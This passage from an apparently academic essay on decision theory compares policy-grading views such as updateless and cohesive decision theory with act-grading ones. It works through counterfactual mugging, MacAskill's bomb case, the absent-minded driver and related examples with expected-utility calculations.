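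An agent who evaluates policies *ex ante*, from the standpoint she had before learning which situation she is in, first lists every rule that assigns an act to each thing she might observe. Here there are two, since Nora has a choice only on tails. The agent then calculates each rule's expected utility from the probabilities that held before the toss. Paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 and refusing is worth $0. Finally, she does whatever the best rule assigns to what she has observed. Nora has observed tails, so she pays.

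She pays knowing that she will get nothing for it. CDT and EDT both imply that she should keep the $100. But they also imply that, if she could have committed herself before the toss, she should have committed to paying. The LessWrong wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* calls this *dynamic inconsistency* and counts it as a fault, because such an agent has a reason to change how it makes decisions.

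One-boxers often ask two-boxers why they aren't rich, but someone who has just paid Omega can't use that argument, because paying left them poorer. According to LessWrong's entry on the case, Nesov noted that the slogan "rationalists should win" could count in favour of refusing. Yudkowsky replied that most people say they would pay if Omega is a regular part of their environment and often asks such questions. That is probably true, but repeated encounters make the problem easier. An act-grader may also tell Nora to pay if she expects to meet Omega every month and paying today makes Omega more likely to reward her later.

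In a symmetrical version, still with a single meeting, Omega asks Nora for $100 however the coin lands, then gives her $10,000 if she would have paid had it landed the other way. Someone who would pay either way always ends up with $9,900, and someone who would refuse either way gets nothing. So a payer needn't care about how she would have done if the coin had landed differently. But this version no longer tests whether she should follow a policy that has turned out badly. Once the coin lands, refusing saves her $100 without affecting the $10,000, so this is Newcomb's problem again.

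### Dai's algorithm and Meacham's strategies

Wei Dai proposed what became updateless decision theory (UDT) in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). He describes an AI's decision algorithm that has access to its own source code, S, and a string of data, X, that records all its memories and observations. Dai treats the world as a program that may run S in several places, including inside a predictor. For each possible output, the algorithm estimates how the world program would run if S returned that output on input X, and it returns the output with the highest expected utility. In counterfactual mugging, the world program has one run for each side of the coin. The output "Give $100" costs $100 in one run and brings in $10,000 in the other, and the algorithm counts both even after it has seen the coin.

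Dai shows that an algorithm can follow the best policy and still learn from what it observes. Suppose balls are drawn without replacement from an urn that holds five red and five white. Before each draw, the algorithm states the probability that the next ball is red, and it scores higher the more probability it gave to the colour drawn. If the first two balls were red, its best answer is 3/8, as it would be for someone who updates in the usual way. Its answer after two reds affects its score only in the runs that begin with two reds, and the third ball is red in three-eighths of those. Counterfactual mugging is different because what Nora would do on tails also affects how much she gets on heads.

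The 2009 algorithm chose one output for the one input it had received. This fails if, say, two copies of it, numbered 1 and 2, win a prize only if one goes left and the other goes right, because choosing an output for input 1 doesn't settle the output for input 2. In February 2010, Dai changed the theory so that it compares complete mappings from inputs to outputs. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the formula. Write f for a mapping, E₁, E₂ and so on for the ways events might unfold, and M(f, E₁) for the probability of E₁ if the algorithm implements f:

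EU(f) = M(f, E₁) × U(E₁) + M(f, E₂) × U(E₂) + …

The algorithm finds the best mapping before it processes any input. It then returns the output that mapping assigns to the input, without needing to calculate expected utility again.

Meacham reached a similar theory from the debate about binding. He wanted to show that disaster isn't inevitable for people who can't bind themselves, such as Eve with her apple. His *cohesive decision theory* evaluates comprehensive strategies. A comprehensive strategy assigns an act to every decision problem, and a decision problem consists of the agent's present probabilities, her present utilities and her options. Write ic for her initial probabilities, iu for her initial utilities, and w₁, w₂ and so on for the possible worlds:

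cohesive EU(strategy) = ic(w₁ : strategy) × iu(w₁) + ic(w₂ : strategy) × iu(w₂) + …

The colon stands for conditional probability in the evidential version of the theory and for causal supposition in the causal version. An agent should perform the act that the best strategy assigns to her present problem, the act she would have bound herself to if she could. Unlike McClennen's resolute chooser, she needn't have made a plan. What she has learned still affects what she should do, because strategies take her present probabilities as an input.

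The two theories differ over what counts as a result of a policy. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem made his forecast before Nora was born. Meacham points out that a causal decision theorist will take both boxes even if she can bind herself, because that cannot affect the forecast. The causal version of his own theory should also have her take both. The evidential version has her take one box, because her strategy is evidence of the forecast. Dai's algorithm also takes one box, but only if the forecast depends on the output of the same computation.

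Meacham's theory also applies to people who may not do what it tells them, and he admits that this has an awkward result. An alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere at her local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so his theory tells her to go. Like the possibilist's advice to Professor Procrastinate, this is bad advice because it ignores what the person is likely to do next.

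Some people asked Meacham why anyone should do what seemed reasonable by their initial probabilities instead of their present ones. He thinks the question is hard to state without assuming the answer. If "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by one's present probabilities, the question assumes the standard theory. If it means following cohesive decision theory, someone who follows that theory is being reasonable now. Meacham concludes that we should judge cohesive decision theory by whether it gives the right answers in particular cases.

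### Avocado or hummus

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* gives a simple example against ex ante evaluation. MacAskill once thought he preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but he has since tasted both and found he prefers hummus. He thinks he should obviously choose hummus, even though avocado has the higher expected utility by his earlier probabilities.

Suppose he was 60% confident that he would prefer avocado, and that the sandwich he prefers is worth 10 to him and the other is worth 4. He could follow any of four rules:

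| Rule | Expected utility before tasting |
|---|---|
| Always choose avocado | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6 |
| Always choose hummus | 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 10 = 6.4 |
| Choose whichever tasted better | 10 |
| Choose whichever tasted worse | 4 |

The best rule by his earlier probabilities is to choose whichever sandwich tasted better, so he should have hummus. Demski made this reply in the comments. MacAskill's objection would work against a theory that used old probabilities to choose between the two sandwiches, but UDT and cohesive decision theory use them to choose between rules, and a rule can depend on how the sandwiches tasted.

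### A bomb in plain sight

MacAskill's other case is much harder to answer. Nora must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb that will slowly burn her to death if she takes it. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago put the bomb in Left if he forecast that she would take Right, and put nothing there if he forecast that she would take Left. He was wrong only once in a trillion trillion forecasts. He left a note saying he expected her to take Right. Nora is the last person in the universe, she has a happy life, and nobody will ever predict her actions again.

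MacAskill doesn't say exactly what the predictor imagined Nora seeing. If he simulated her looking at an *empty* Left box, a bomb there means that he made a mistake, and even UDT tells her to take Right. In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, a post from July 2026, Schmied removes the ambiguity by stipulating that the predictor forecast what she would do on seeing a bomb in Left. If she would take Left whenever it was empty, her two rules compare like this:

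| On seeing a bomb in Left | If the predictor is right | If he is wrong (1 in 10²⁴) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take Right | Bomb in Left: loses $100 | Left is empty: loses nothing | Just under $100 |
| Take Left | Left is empty: loses nothing | Bomb in Left: burns to death | The cost of burning ÷ 10²⁴ |

Taking Left is the better rule unless burning to death is worse for Nora than losing $10²⁶ ($100 × 10²⁴). It is hard to believe that it is worse, since people run a far greater risk of burning to death when they drive across town to save $100. So under UDT, as under FDT, Nora should take Left even though she can see the bomb.

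MacAskill thinks this violates Guaranteed Payoffs, which he thinks any plausible decision theory should satisfy. Under this principle, an agent who is certain which state of the world she is in and how much utility each act would bring her should choose the act that brings her the most. Some people think that nobody should ever be completely certain of such things. MacAskill answers that a person is certain of whatever belongs to her evidence, and that a similar principle would hold for near-certainty anyway.

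Several commenters replied that the principle has unwelcome results too. They mentioned Parfit's Hitchhiker, in which Nora is dying in the desert and a driver will rescue her only if he foresees that she'll pay him $1,000 in town. Under Guaranteed Payoffs, she should keep the money once she reaches the cash machine, so a driver who knew that she followed the principle would leave her to die. Another commenter imagined a predictor who offers her a bet on a fair coin, in which she stands to win two dollars or lose one. The predictor pays her when she wins only if she would pay when she loses, so someone who follows Guaranteed Payoffs can't win the two dollars.

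MacAskill can answer as Joyce's Rachel would, that it is good to be someone who pays and irrational to pay. But most people feel differently about paying the driver and taking the bomb, and Gauthier's 1994 account explains why. On that account, Nora should keep a commitment only if she expects to be better off keeping it than if she had never made it. Suppose she committed herself to the best policy before each of these problems began:

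| Situation | Best policy ex ante | Guaranteed Payoffs | Gauthier's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent boxes, B is full | Leave the $1,000 | Take both | Leave the $1,000 |
| Safe in town after the rescue | Pay the driver | Don't pay | Pay the driver |
| Omega's coin has landed tails | Pay Omega | Don't pay | Don't pay |
| Bomb in Left | Take Left | Take Right | Take Right |

Without her commitment, Nora would have died in the desert, so she should pay the driver. Without a commitment to take Left, she would have lost $100 and lived, so she should take Right. Gauthier's column seems the most sensible of the three. But on this view she would refuse to pay Omega on tails. Omega can foresee this, so she gets nothing on heads and gives up a policy with an expected value of $4,950. Someone who evaluates policies ex ante will say that she has turned down a good bet because she might lose it.

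### How she came to be there

Demski, whose comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* defend UDT, thinks of Bomb as a bet. He holds that anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind a definite way of putting agents into it, which he calls its *construction*. The construction supplies the probabilities, and we should judge agents by how well they do on average when put through it. Bomb's construction includes the predictor's error rate, so people who would take Left do better on average. If the problem were only that Left would kill Nora and Right would cost her $100, UDT would recommend Right. CDT and EDT treat the two problems as the same.

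Demski also puts this in terms of game theory. We can draw Bomb as a tree with a single player, in which chance decides whether the predictor makes a mistake. UDT picks the strategy with the best average outcome over the whole tree. It drops the usual further requirement, *subgame perfection*, that the strategy also be best from each later point onwards. Guaranteed Payoffs applies a similar requirement to someone who knows exactly where she is in the tree. So the disagreement is over whether a good strategy has to stay good at every point where the player might have to act on it.

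Demski compares a person who sees the bomb and regrets her policy to a gambler who made an excellent bet, lost, and complains that the bet was irrational. Another commenter, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares MacAskill's judgement to calling people stupid for boarding a plane that crashed. I don't think these comparisons work. The gambler has already lost his money and the passengers can't get off, but Nora can still take Right. She is more like a gambler who has lost but not yet paid, and who could walk away unpunished. We may think he should pay because he owes someone the money, but Nora doesn't owe the dead predictor anything.

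Soares gives a more ambitious defence in MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*. In his example, an agent can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray has hit her brain and will make her do the opposite of what she normally would, in which case she'll need a hospital check costing $1,000. The problem also stipulates that she knows she'll take the $100 if and only if the ray has hit her. A follower of EDT takes $1, because taking $100 would be evidence of a $1,000 bill. A follower of CDT or FDT takes the $100 anyway, so the stipulation can't be true of her. Soares concludes that the way an agent decides helps determine which situations she can be in, and that a good decision theory makes the bad ones impossible.

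Soares applies this to XOR Blackmail, in which Nora gets a letter demanding $1,000 and has to work out what it implies about whether she has termites. To make his forecast, the predictor had to imagine her holding the letter in a house without termites. If she would refuse to pay there, that situation is contradictory and will never arise. Soares therefore thinks that Nora, with the letter in her hand, shouldn't assume that her situation is consistent. He says that "forcing the contradiction never works, but it always would've worked, which is sufficient", so she should refuse and help ensure that people without termites don't get letters.

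If the predictor in Bomb were perfect, this argument would be a good defence of taking Left, because nobody who would take Left could ever see a bomb there. But he makes a mistake once in 10²⁴ times, so Nora's situation is possible, and she will burn if she takes Left. The argument doesn't apply to counterfactual mugging, because paying Omega doesn't make it impossible for the coin to land tails. In both cases, a defender has to argue that the policy does better on average.

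One commenter on MacAskill's critique explores another defence. If the predictor simulated Nora looking at a bomb in Left, she can't tell whether she is the simulation. If she is, taking Left will save the real Nora $100 and burn nobody. This might persuade her to take Left if she cares equally about both of them. But suppose she cares only about herself, whichever of the two she is. If she is simulated, the simulation will end as soon as she chooses, so her choice makes no difference to her. If she is real, taking Left kills her, so she should take Right. UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness, because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world, which don't specify which person is her. The commenter thinks this is a problem for a theory of human choice, but not for the design of an AI, which needn't be selfish.

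Another commenter answered that even a selfish Nora would want to bind herself to Left before opening her eyes. But she didn't bind herself, and the first commenter could find no reply to this except to show that selfish values are mistaken.

### Which starting probabilities?

All the ex ante figures depend on the point from which we look forward. In counterfactual mugging, the natural point is just before the toss, because Omega says that the coin is fair. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, another LessWrong post, asks where the two probabilities of one half come from. They might describe the coin or Nora's ignorance, and the difference matters if the coin is deterministic. Suppose that instead of tossing a coin, Omega checks whether the answer to a long calculation is odd or even. Before Nora works it out, she is 50% confident of each, but only one answer was ever possible.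 If she pays after learning the answer, she does so because of a case that could never have happened.

A comment under Nesov's post introduces another predictor, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have *refused* Omega on tails. Suppose Nora opens a box from which No-mega emerges with probability p and Omega otherwise. The rule of paying Omega on tails is worth (1 − p) × $4,950, and the rule of refusing is worth p × $10,000, so paying is the better rule only if p is below about 33%. When Omega emerges and the coin lands tails, what Nora should do therefore depends on how likely No-mega was to emerge, even though she now knows that it didn't. Outside the example, Nora wouldn't be told p. She would have to estimate how common the two sorts of predictor are, and *Counterfactual Mugging* doesn't explain how to do this.

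Meacham considers three readings of "initial probabilities". They might be the first probabilities the agent ever had, but he sees no good reason to favour her first opinions over, say, her last. He prefers the probabilities she ought to have if she had no evidence. He also mentions Dennis Whitcomb's suggestion that they might be those of an ideal person in her situation. The choice can change what she should do. Suppose Nora was certain from birth that box B was empty. By her own first probabilities, one-boxing never looked profitable, so she should take both boxes. By the probabilities of someone with no evidence, one-boxing may be the better strategy, in which case she should leave the $1,000 even if box B is empty.

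Meacham gives a second formula, which uses the agent's present utilities and averages over what she now thinks her initial probabilities might have been. It lets her follow the theory even if her tastes have changed or she can't remember her initial probabilities.

MacAskill raises the related question of whose probabilities count. Yudkowsky and Soares ask which decision theory we would want a beloved daughter to follow, and MacAskill says this depends on what he knows. Suppose long-dead predictors have filled some opaque boxes. If he doesn't know what is inside, he hopes she follows EDT or FDT, but if he does know, he hopes she follows CDT. One commenter would want her to follow FDT in either case. But if a parent's knowledge can change which policy is best for her, her own knowledge might do the same.

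Soares's correspondent makes this objection. He accepts that FDT is best ex ante, but thinks that someone who cares about how her own life goes from now on should do whatever is best given what she now knows. In his reply for MIRI, Soares says that even a follower of CDT should commit now to acting like a follower of FDT in problems that begin in the future. He has made the same commitment about problems that began in the past. To show why, he describes a researcher who has a copy of an AI system's original code and could release a virus that would do $150 million of damage to each of them. Only the researcher can stop the virus, and he will charge $100 million to do so. He will release it only if the old code makes him confident that the system will pay. The system can rewrite itself before he decides, but this would not change his forecast, so a system that follows CDT sees no benefit in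 rewriting itself, and it pays. A system that follows FDT refuses to pay. Soares admits that no argument could persuade a perfectly consistent follower of CDT to care about problems that began in her past.

UDT's defenders disagree about how far back to go. In the comments on Schmied's post, one reader suggests that Nora should imagine committing herself at any time before she learned that she would face the problem. For XOR Blackmail, that means before the letter came, but not necessarily before the house had termites. Another reader considers setting aside nearly everything she has learned. She would then lose her evidence that many people share her values, so the best policy might give more weight to values she doesn't hold. Schmied thinks this goes only part of the way, because the reader's conclusion relies on some knowledge of what sort of universe Nora lives in, which she would lack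 if she set aside everything. Schmied also mentions a 2023 attempt by Macé, Clifton and Kollin to let an updateless agent use some of what it learns, so that a badly informed earlier self doesn't bind it forever, but he doubts that it works.

### Commitment without the word "rational"

Schmied proposes that we stop calling UDT and FDT theories of rational choice. Everyone agrees that it is beneficial to commit in advance to resisting a blackmailer who can foresee your choices. So, he argues, Nora should make one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed herself to. Schmied calls this "the great commitment". Someone who has made it will pay Omega and take Left. She needn't believe that these acts are rational or that she can change the past, because she acts out of loyalty to her past self. Schmied describes a man who sees the bomb, weeps and reaches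 for the other box, but finds that he can't betray himself.

This makes it easier to imagine a sane person taking Left, but it doesn't give her a reason to do so if she never made the commitment. UDT applies to her whether or not she made it. Schmied replies that anyone can make the commitment today, and that hardly anyone has been predicted in detail before now. That may be true of most people, but it doesn't help Nora if she first hears of the predictor when she sees his note.

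Dai commented that he didn't want to give up the word "rational". He admitted he was confused about what it means, but he thought we should first rule out a simpler account, on which we should always do what is rational. He saw finding such an account as a central aim of theories like UDT.

Schmied agrees that his proposal ultimately fails. He offers it as a starting point, and in *Decision theory and metaphysics*, a series of posts that includes it, he argues that the full theory needs claims about what exists. In counterfactual mugging, for example, if there is another Nora for whom the coin landed heads, this Nora's willingness to pay leaves the two of them $9,900 better off overall. If there isn't, only Omega gains from her $100.

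## Does grading policies collapse into grading acts?

Someone who acts on the best policy grades her acts indirectly, by their fit with a rule. In the 1950s and 1960s, moral philosophers argued over whether a theory that grades acts this way can differ from one that grades them directly, and whether it should.

In a 1965 book, David Lyons examined theories that judge an act by how well things would go if everyone did the same. He argued that once the description of the act covers every feature that affects the results, including what other people do, these theories recommend exactly what act utilitarianism recommends. Suppose a lawn can survive a few people crossing it each day but not hundreds. If Nora's act is described only as "crossing the lawn", it seems to be wrong on these theories, even on a day when nobody else crosses. A fuller description is "crossing the lawn when hardly anyone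 else does". If people crossed only in those circumstances, the lawn would survive and they would save some time, so her crossing would be right.

J. J. C. Smart attacked coarser rules in 1956. Suppose the best simple rule is "keep your promises", and Nora is sure that breaking one particular promise would do more good, even counting the damage to trust. Smart would accuse her of "rule worship" if she kept the promise only because the rule is good in general.

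A policy in decision theory assigns an act to every piece of information the agent might receive, so it can be as fine-grained as anyone likes. This seems to create a dilemma. If the best policy always picks the best act, grading policies adds nothing to grading acts. If it sometimes picks a worse act, following it in those cases looks like rule worship, which is roughly MacAskill's view of taking the box with the bomb.

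### When the best policy is a list of best acts

Schwarz's blog post *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* puts the question more exactly. A plan is *rationally choosable* if it would be rational to choose it from all the possible plans. It is *rationally implementable* if, at each choice point, the agent could rationally do what the plan prescribes. Grading policies collapses into grading acts if the choosable plans are always the same as the implementable ones.

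In everyday cases, grading policies gives the same results as grading acts. Suppose Nora will hear a weather forecast before she decides whether to take an umbrella. Taking it is worth 6 to her in any weather. Leaving it is worth 10 if the day is dry and −10 if it rains. There is a 40% chance that the forecast will be for rain. It rains 80% of the time after a forecast of rain and 10% of the time after a forecast of dry weather. So leaving the umbrella is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−10) = −6 after a forecast of rain, and 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8 after a forecast of dry weather.

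Write π for a policy, o₁, o₂ and so on for the observations she might make, and π(o₁) for the act that the policy assigns to o₁. Then:

EU(π) = P(o₁) × EU(π(o₁) | o₁) + P(o₂) × EU(π(o₂) | o₂) + …

| If the forecast is for rain | If the forecast is for dry weather | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Take it | Leave it | 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 8 = 7.2 |
| Take it | Take it | 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 6 |
| Leave it | Leave it | 0.4 × (−6) + 0.6 × 8 = 2.4 |
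| Leave it | Take it | 0.4 × (−6) + 0.6 × 6 = 1.2 |

Each act appears in only one term of the sum. If Nora changes what she would do after a forecast of rain, the term for a dry forecast stays the same. So she can find the best policy by choosing the best act for each forecast separately, and she does just as well if she waits for the forecast and then chooses.

This works because her policy makes no difference to how likely each forecast is, or to what a forecast indicates about the weather. Whenever both of these things hold, the best policy picks the best act after every observation that has some chance of occurring. (An observation with no chance of occurring adds nothing to the sum, so there the best policy may prescribe anything.)

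A similar result covers choices that Nora makes one after another. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe it as well known. Suppose an agent always remembers what she knew and did, and faces a finite problem in which chance doesn't respond to her strategy. Then a strategy is best in advance if and only if no other way of continuing would be better at any point she can reach by following it. The result doesn't cover Eve's case, because she has infinitely many slices of apple.

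### When observations depend on the policy

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, Nora's policy affects how likely she is to see a full box. The sum then needs the policy inside its probabilities:

EU(π) = P(o₁ | π) × EU(π(o₁) | o₁, π) + P(o₂ | π) × EU(π(o₂) | o₂, π) + …

Suppose that she would take both boxes if she saw B empty, and that the predictor is right 99% of the time.

| On seeing B full | Term for a full box | Term for an empty box | Total |
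|---|---|---|---|
| Take B alone | 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 | 0.01 × $1,000 = $10 | $990,010 |
| Take both | 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $10,010 | 0.99 × $1,000 = $990 | $11,000 |

If the chance of a full box were the same in both rows, taking both boxes would have the higher expected payoff, by $1,000 times that chance. But the policy of taking both cuts the chance of a full box from 99% to 1%. So the best policy includes leaving the $1,000, which is the worse act once she sees the million.

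Describing her situation in more detail, as Lyons did with the lawn, won't restore the equivalence. Nora already knows everything that matters about the boxes, and leaving the $1,000 behind still costs her $1,000. The policy is better because of the forecast, and the forecast isn't a result of any act that conforms to the policy. Some moral rules do good in a similar way. People who know that their neighbours accept a rule against breaking promises can plan accordingly, and they benefit even if nobody is ever tempted to break one. Lyons's equivalence holds for theories that count only the results of the conforming acts, so a rule utilitarianism that also counts the results of people's accepting the rule can still differ from act utilitarianism.

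Smart could still call Nora a policy worshipper for leaving the money. But his charge and Lyons's equivalence can't both apply to her, because the policy isn't redundant here.

A policy can also affect what an observation *indicates*, even without a predictor. Piccione and Rubinstein give an example in which a person learns something and later forgets it. Here is a version with payoffs added. Nora sees a fair coin land. She can stop and take $2, or go on. If she goes on, she will forget how the coin landed and have to guess. A correct guess pays $3 for heads and $4 for tails, and a wrong one costs her $6.

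Her best policy is to stop on heads, go on after tails, and guess tails, which is worth 0.5 × $2 + 0.5 × $4 = $3. When she reaches the guess, she can infer that the coin landed tails, but only because her policy has her stop on heads. Under the reverse policy of stopping on tails, going on after heads and guessing heads, reaching the guess would indicate heads. That policy is worth only $2.50, yet it passes a test of each act on its own, because she would do worse if she changed any one act and kept the others. On seeing tails, for example, she does better to stop than to go on and wrongly guess heads.

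The best policy has a different weakness. If the coin lands heads, Nora would rather go on and guess heads for $3 than stop for $2. She can't do this, because when she has to guess, she won't remember that she changed her plan.

### The absent-minded driver

In Piccione and Rubinstein's main example, which also has no coin toss, Nora is in a bar late at night, planning her drive home. The first highway exit leads to a dangerous area, which is worth 0 to her. The second leads home, which is worth 4, and if she passes both she will end up at a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look alike, and when she reaches one she can't remember whether she has already passed another.

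If she must settle on one act for every exit, she should continue, since always leaving gets her 0 and always continuing gets her 1. She can do better by leaving it to chance each time. If she continues with probability p at each exit, she reaches the motel with probability p² and home with probability p × (1 − p):

EU = p² × 1 + p × (1 − p) × 4 = 4p − 3p²

This is highest when p is 2/3, and is then worth 4/3.

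Now she comes to an exit. On her plan, she reaches the second exit two-thirds as often as the first, so it seems she should be 60% confident that this is the first. Suppose she reconsiders p for the rest of her drive. If this is the first exit, the drive is worth 4p − 3p², as before. If it is the second, it is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 4 = 4 − 3p. So she expects:

0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p)

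Keeping p at 2/3 is worth 1.6, and changing it to 1/3 is worth 1.8. She seems to have a reason to abandon her plan, although she always knew that she would reach an exit and her preferences haven't changed since the bar. But changing the plan would also change what she should believe, because someone who seldom continues is more likely to be at the first exit. Piccione and Rubinstein calculate that her plan and her beliefs are consistent only if she leaves with probability 5/9. That plan is worth only about 1.19 when evaluated from the bar.

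Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, argue that the considerations at the two stages differ but there is no paradox. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), responding to critics in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, explain that the driver in this analysis controls only her current act and holds the rest fixed. So Nora should assume that she continues with probability 2/3 at the other exit, whatever she does at this one. Leaving is then worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. If she continues and this is the first exit, she goes on to the second and gets 4 a third of the time and 1 otherwise, an average of 2. If this is the second, she gets 1. Continuing is therefore also worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, so she has no reason to depart from her plan. *The Forgetful Passenger*, a follow-up to *The Absent-Minded Driver*, says that in general the decision that is optimal when planning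 is also optimal when acting.

In a LessWrong post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Dai asks why Aumann and colleagues didn't have the driver remember or recompute the best plan and carry it out, as she would under UDT. He points out that several choices can pass their test, though only one is the best plan. The test also gives no answer if Nora can't randomise. If she always continues, she is 50% confident that this is the first exit, so leaving is worth 0.5 × 4 = 2 and continuing is worth 1. But if she always leaves, this must be the first exit, and she would do better to continue and leave at the next one. Neither act passes, although always continuing is the better plan.

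In another calculation, a commenter on Dai's post lets Nora's confidence that she is at the first exit vary with each p she considers, which makes the best p about 0.53. The commenter explains that this is the wrong quantity to maximise, because it counts a drive past both exits twice, once for each decision, though the drive has only one payoff.

| How Nora chooses at an exit | Chance of continuing | Value from the bar |
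|---|---|---|
| Carries out the best plan | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Holds her act at the other exit fixed | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Chooses one p for both exits, with beliefs that vary with p | 0.53 | 1.28 |
| Chooses one p for both exits, with beliefs that fit the plan she already has | 0.44 | 1.19 |

Piccione and Rubinstein doubt that Nora should always hold her other act fixed. She could equally well expect that whatever she decides at one exit she would also decide at the other. They find both assumptions appealing and neither universally valid, although they think that committing to the best plan in advance is "obviously the normative rule of behavior". They also suggest that maximising expected utility may itself be the problem here, because whether Nora is at the second exit depends on what she did at the first, and Savage's states don't depend on what the agent does. In *A Comment on the Absent-Minded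 Driver Paradox*, the remedy is instead to describe the problem so that no driver faces the same information twice on one journey.

When Nora can randomise, the reply by Aumann and colleagues answers Smart's charge against the best plan, since the plan never requires an act that she should think worse. But it doesn't show that the plan is redundant. At the exit, leaving and continuing are tied at 1.6, so she has no reason there to continue two-thirds of the time rather than in any other proportion, and she gets that figure from the plan. If she can't randomise, the best plan does conflict with their way of grading acts.

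### Should a plan count as evidence?

Decision theories disagree about whether observations depend on a policy. If Nora follows CDT and learns of the transparent problem after the predictor has left, she will treat the chance of a full box as the same under every policy. For her, each act again has its own term, and taking both boxes is best when she sees that B is full.

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, prove a general result of this kind. They model an agent who alternates between acting and observing. A hidden state of the world, such as the contents of an opaque box or a fact about her own constitution, influences both what she does and what she sees. To choose well, she has to estimate how likely each hidden state is, and there are two ways to extend EDT to this setting. Under *action-evidential* decision theory, she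 treats only her next act as evidence about the hidden state, whereas under *policy-evidential* decision theory, she treats everything she plans to do from now on as evidence.

CDT has just one extension. An agent who follows CDT calculates what would happen if she set her acts by intervention, and an act set this way is no evidence about the hidden state. Her later acts can't affect what she sees next, because in this model causes come before their effects. So she expects the same next observation whether she considers one act or a whole policy.

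Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a parasite that causes unpleasant symptoms and makes its hosts fond of cats. The agent may soon meet a kitten. Stroking it would be pleasant and wouldn't infect her, but infected people are more likely to do it. Before any meeting, she can pay a doctor to test her and remove any parasite.

| Theory | What she counts as evidence about the parasite | Sees the doctor? | Strokes the kitten? |
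|---|---|---|---|
| Action-evidential | What has happened so far and her next act | Yes | No |
| Policy-evidential | What has happened so far and everything she plans to do | No | No |
| Causal | Only what has happened so far | Yes | Yes |

Suppose an agent would lose 10 by leaving the parasite untreated, and the doctor charges 4. If she is 50% confident that she has the parasite, she expects to lose 5 by staying away, so she pays the doctor. Now suppose she considers that she wouldn't stroke a kitten if she met one, and this lowers her confidence to 20%. She then expects to lose only 2 by staying away, so she doesn't go. Unlike the action-evidential agent, the policy-evidential agent reasons in this second way before she has seen any kitten.

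It is hard to see how planning not to stroke a kitten could be a reason to skip the doctor, and the case seems to count against EDT in general and policy-evidential theory in particular. The case also shows that a theorist who grades policies needn't agree with UDT. If the policy-evidential agent can look into box B before she chooses, she will avoid looking, because she knows she would take both boxes once she saw what was inside. She evaluates whole policies, but she uses everything she has learned so far to do it.

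Everitt and colleagues also consider whether she could make rain less likely by planning to do something very improbable if it rains. She can't, because they require a policy to be one she would still choose at each later point, and if it did rain, the improbable act would usually not be the best one. In effect, each act in the policy is evaluated separately when the time comes. UDT has no such requirement, which is why Nora leaves the $1,000 when she sees the million.

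### Two copies who must differ

Dai revised UDT because of a case, described in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*, in which choosing one output at a time differs from choosing a whole policy.

Two copies of an agent receive the numbers 1 and 2 and can't communicate. Each chooses A or B. If they choose differently, each wins $10, and if they choose alike, neither wins anything. McAllister gives the formula for the first version of the theory. Write X for the input the algorithm has received, Y for an output it might give, and M(X, Y, E₁) for the probability that events would unfold as E₁ if it gave output Y to input X:

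EU(Y, given X) = M(X, Y, E₁) × U(E₁) + M(X, Y, E₂) × U(E₂) + …

Copy 1 has to assign a probability to what copy 2 will do. If she thinks copy 2 is equally likely to choose A or B, each of her options has an expected value of 0.5 × $20 = $10 for the pair, so they tie. Copy 2 faces the same tie. If the algorithm breaks ties alphabetically, both choose A and win nothing.

In the revised version, each copy compares all four mappings:

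| Output for 1 | Output for 2 | Joint winnings |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $20 |
| B | A | $20 |
| B | B | $0 |

Two mappings tie for best, but the alphabetical rule now does no harm. Both copies use it to select the same mapping, "A for 1 and B for 2", and each then picks the letter that mapping assigns to her number, so they choose differently and win.

One could defend the first version by giving the copies better probabilities. If copy 1 is certain that copy 2 will choose B, and copy 2 is certain that copy 1 will choose A, each will choose correctly. But the copies would then have solved the problem before they calculated anything, and we would need to explain how their certainties came to match.

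This case differs from the transparent version of Newcomb's problem because no act in the best policy looks worse when the time comes. Given that copy 2 will choose B, copy 1 does best to choose A, so nobody could accuse the copies of rule worship. But grading each act by what it would achieve, with the other copy's choice held fixed, isn't enough to find the best policy. If both copies tossed coins, they would win only half the time, yet neither could improve their chances by changing her own method alone. Piccione and Rubinstein's forgetful people can get stuck with a worse policy in the same way, and the ethicist Donald Regan built a moral theory from this gap between individual and joint success.

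People who can talk beforehand would agree on who should choose what. A policy theorist can say that the mapping serves the same purpose for copies who never get to talk.

### Is adopting a policy just another act?

An act-grader may still suspect that policies need no separate treatment, because adopting a policy is something Nora does and so can be graded by its results, like any other act.

The agent can sometimes bind herself to taking only B. In another of Everitt and colleagues' examples, she can pay $300,000 to sign a contract that will cost her $2,000 if she takes both boxes. Once she has signed, taking both leaves her $1,000 worse off than taking B alone, so she takes only B. An agent who follows CDT signs if the predictor hasn't yet made his forecast. If he is right 99% of the time, she then expects 0.99 × $1,000,000 − $300,000 = $690,000, compared with $11,000 if she doesn't sign.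 If he has already made his forecast, she doesn't sign.

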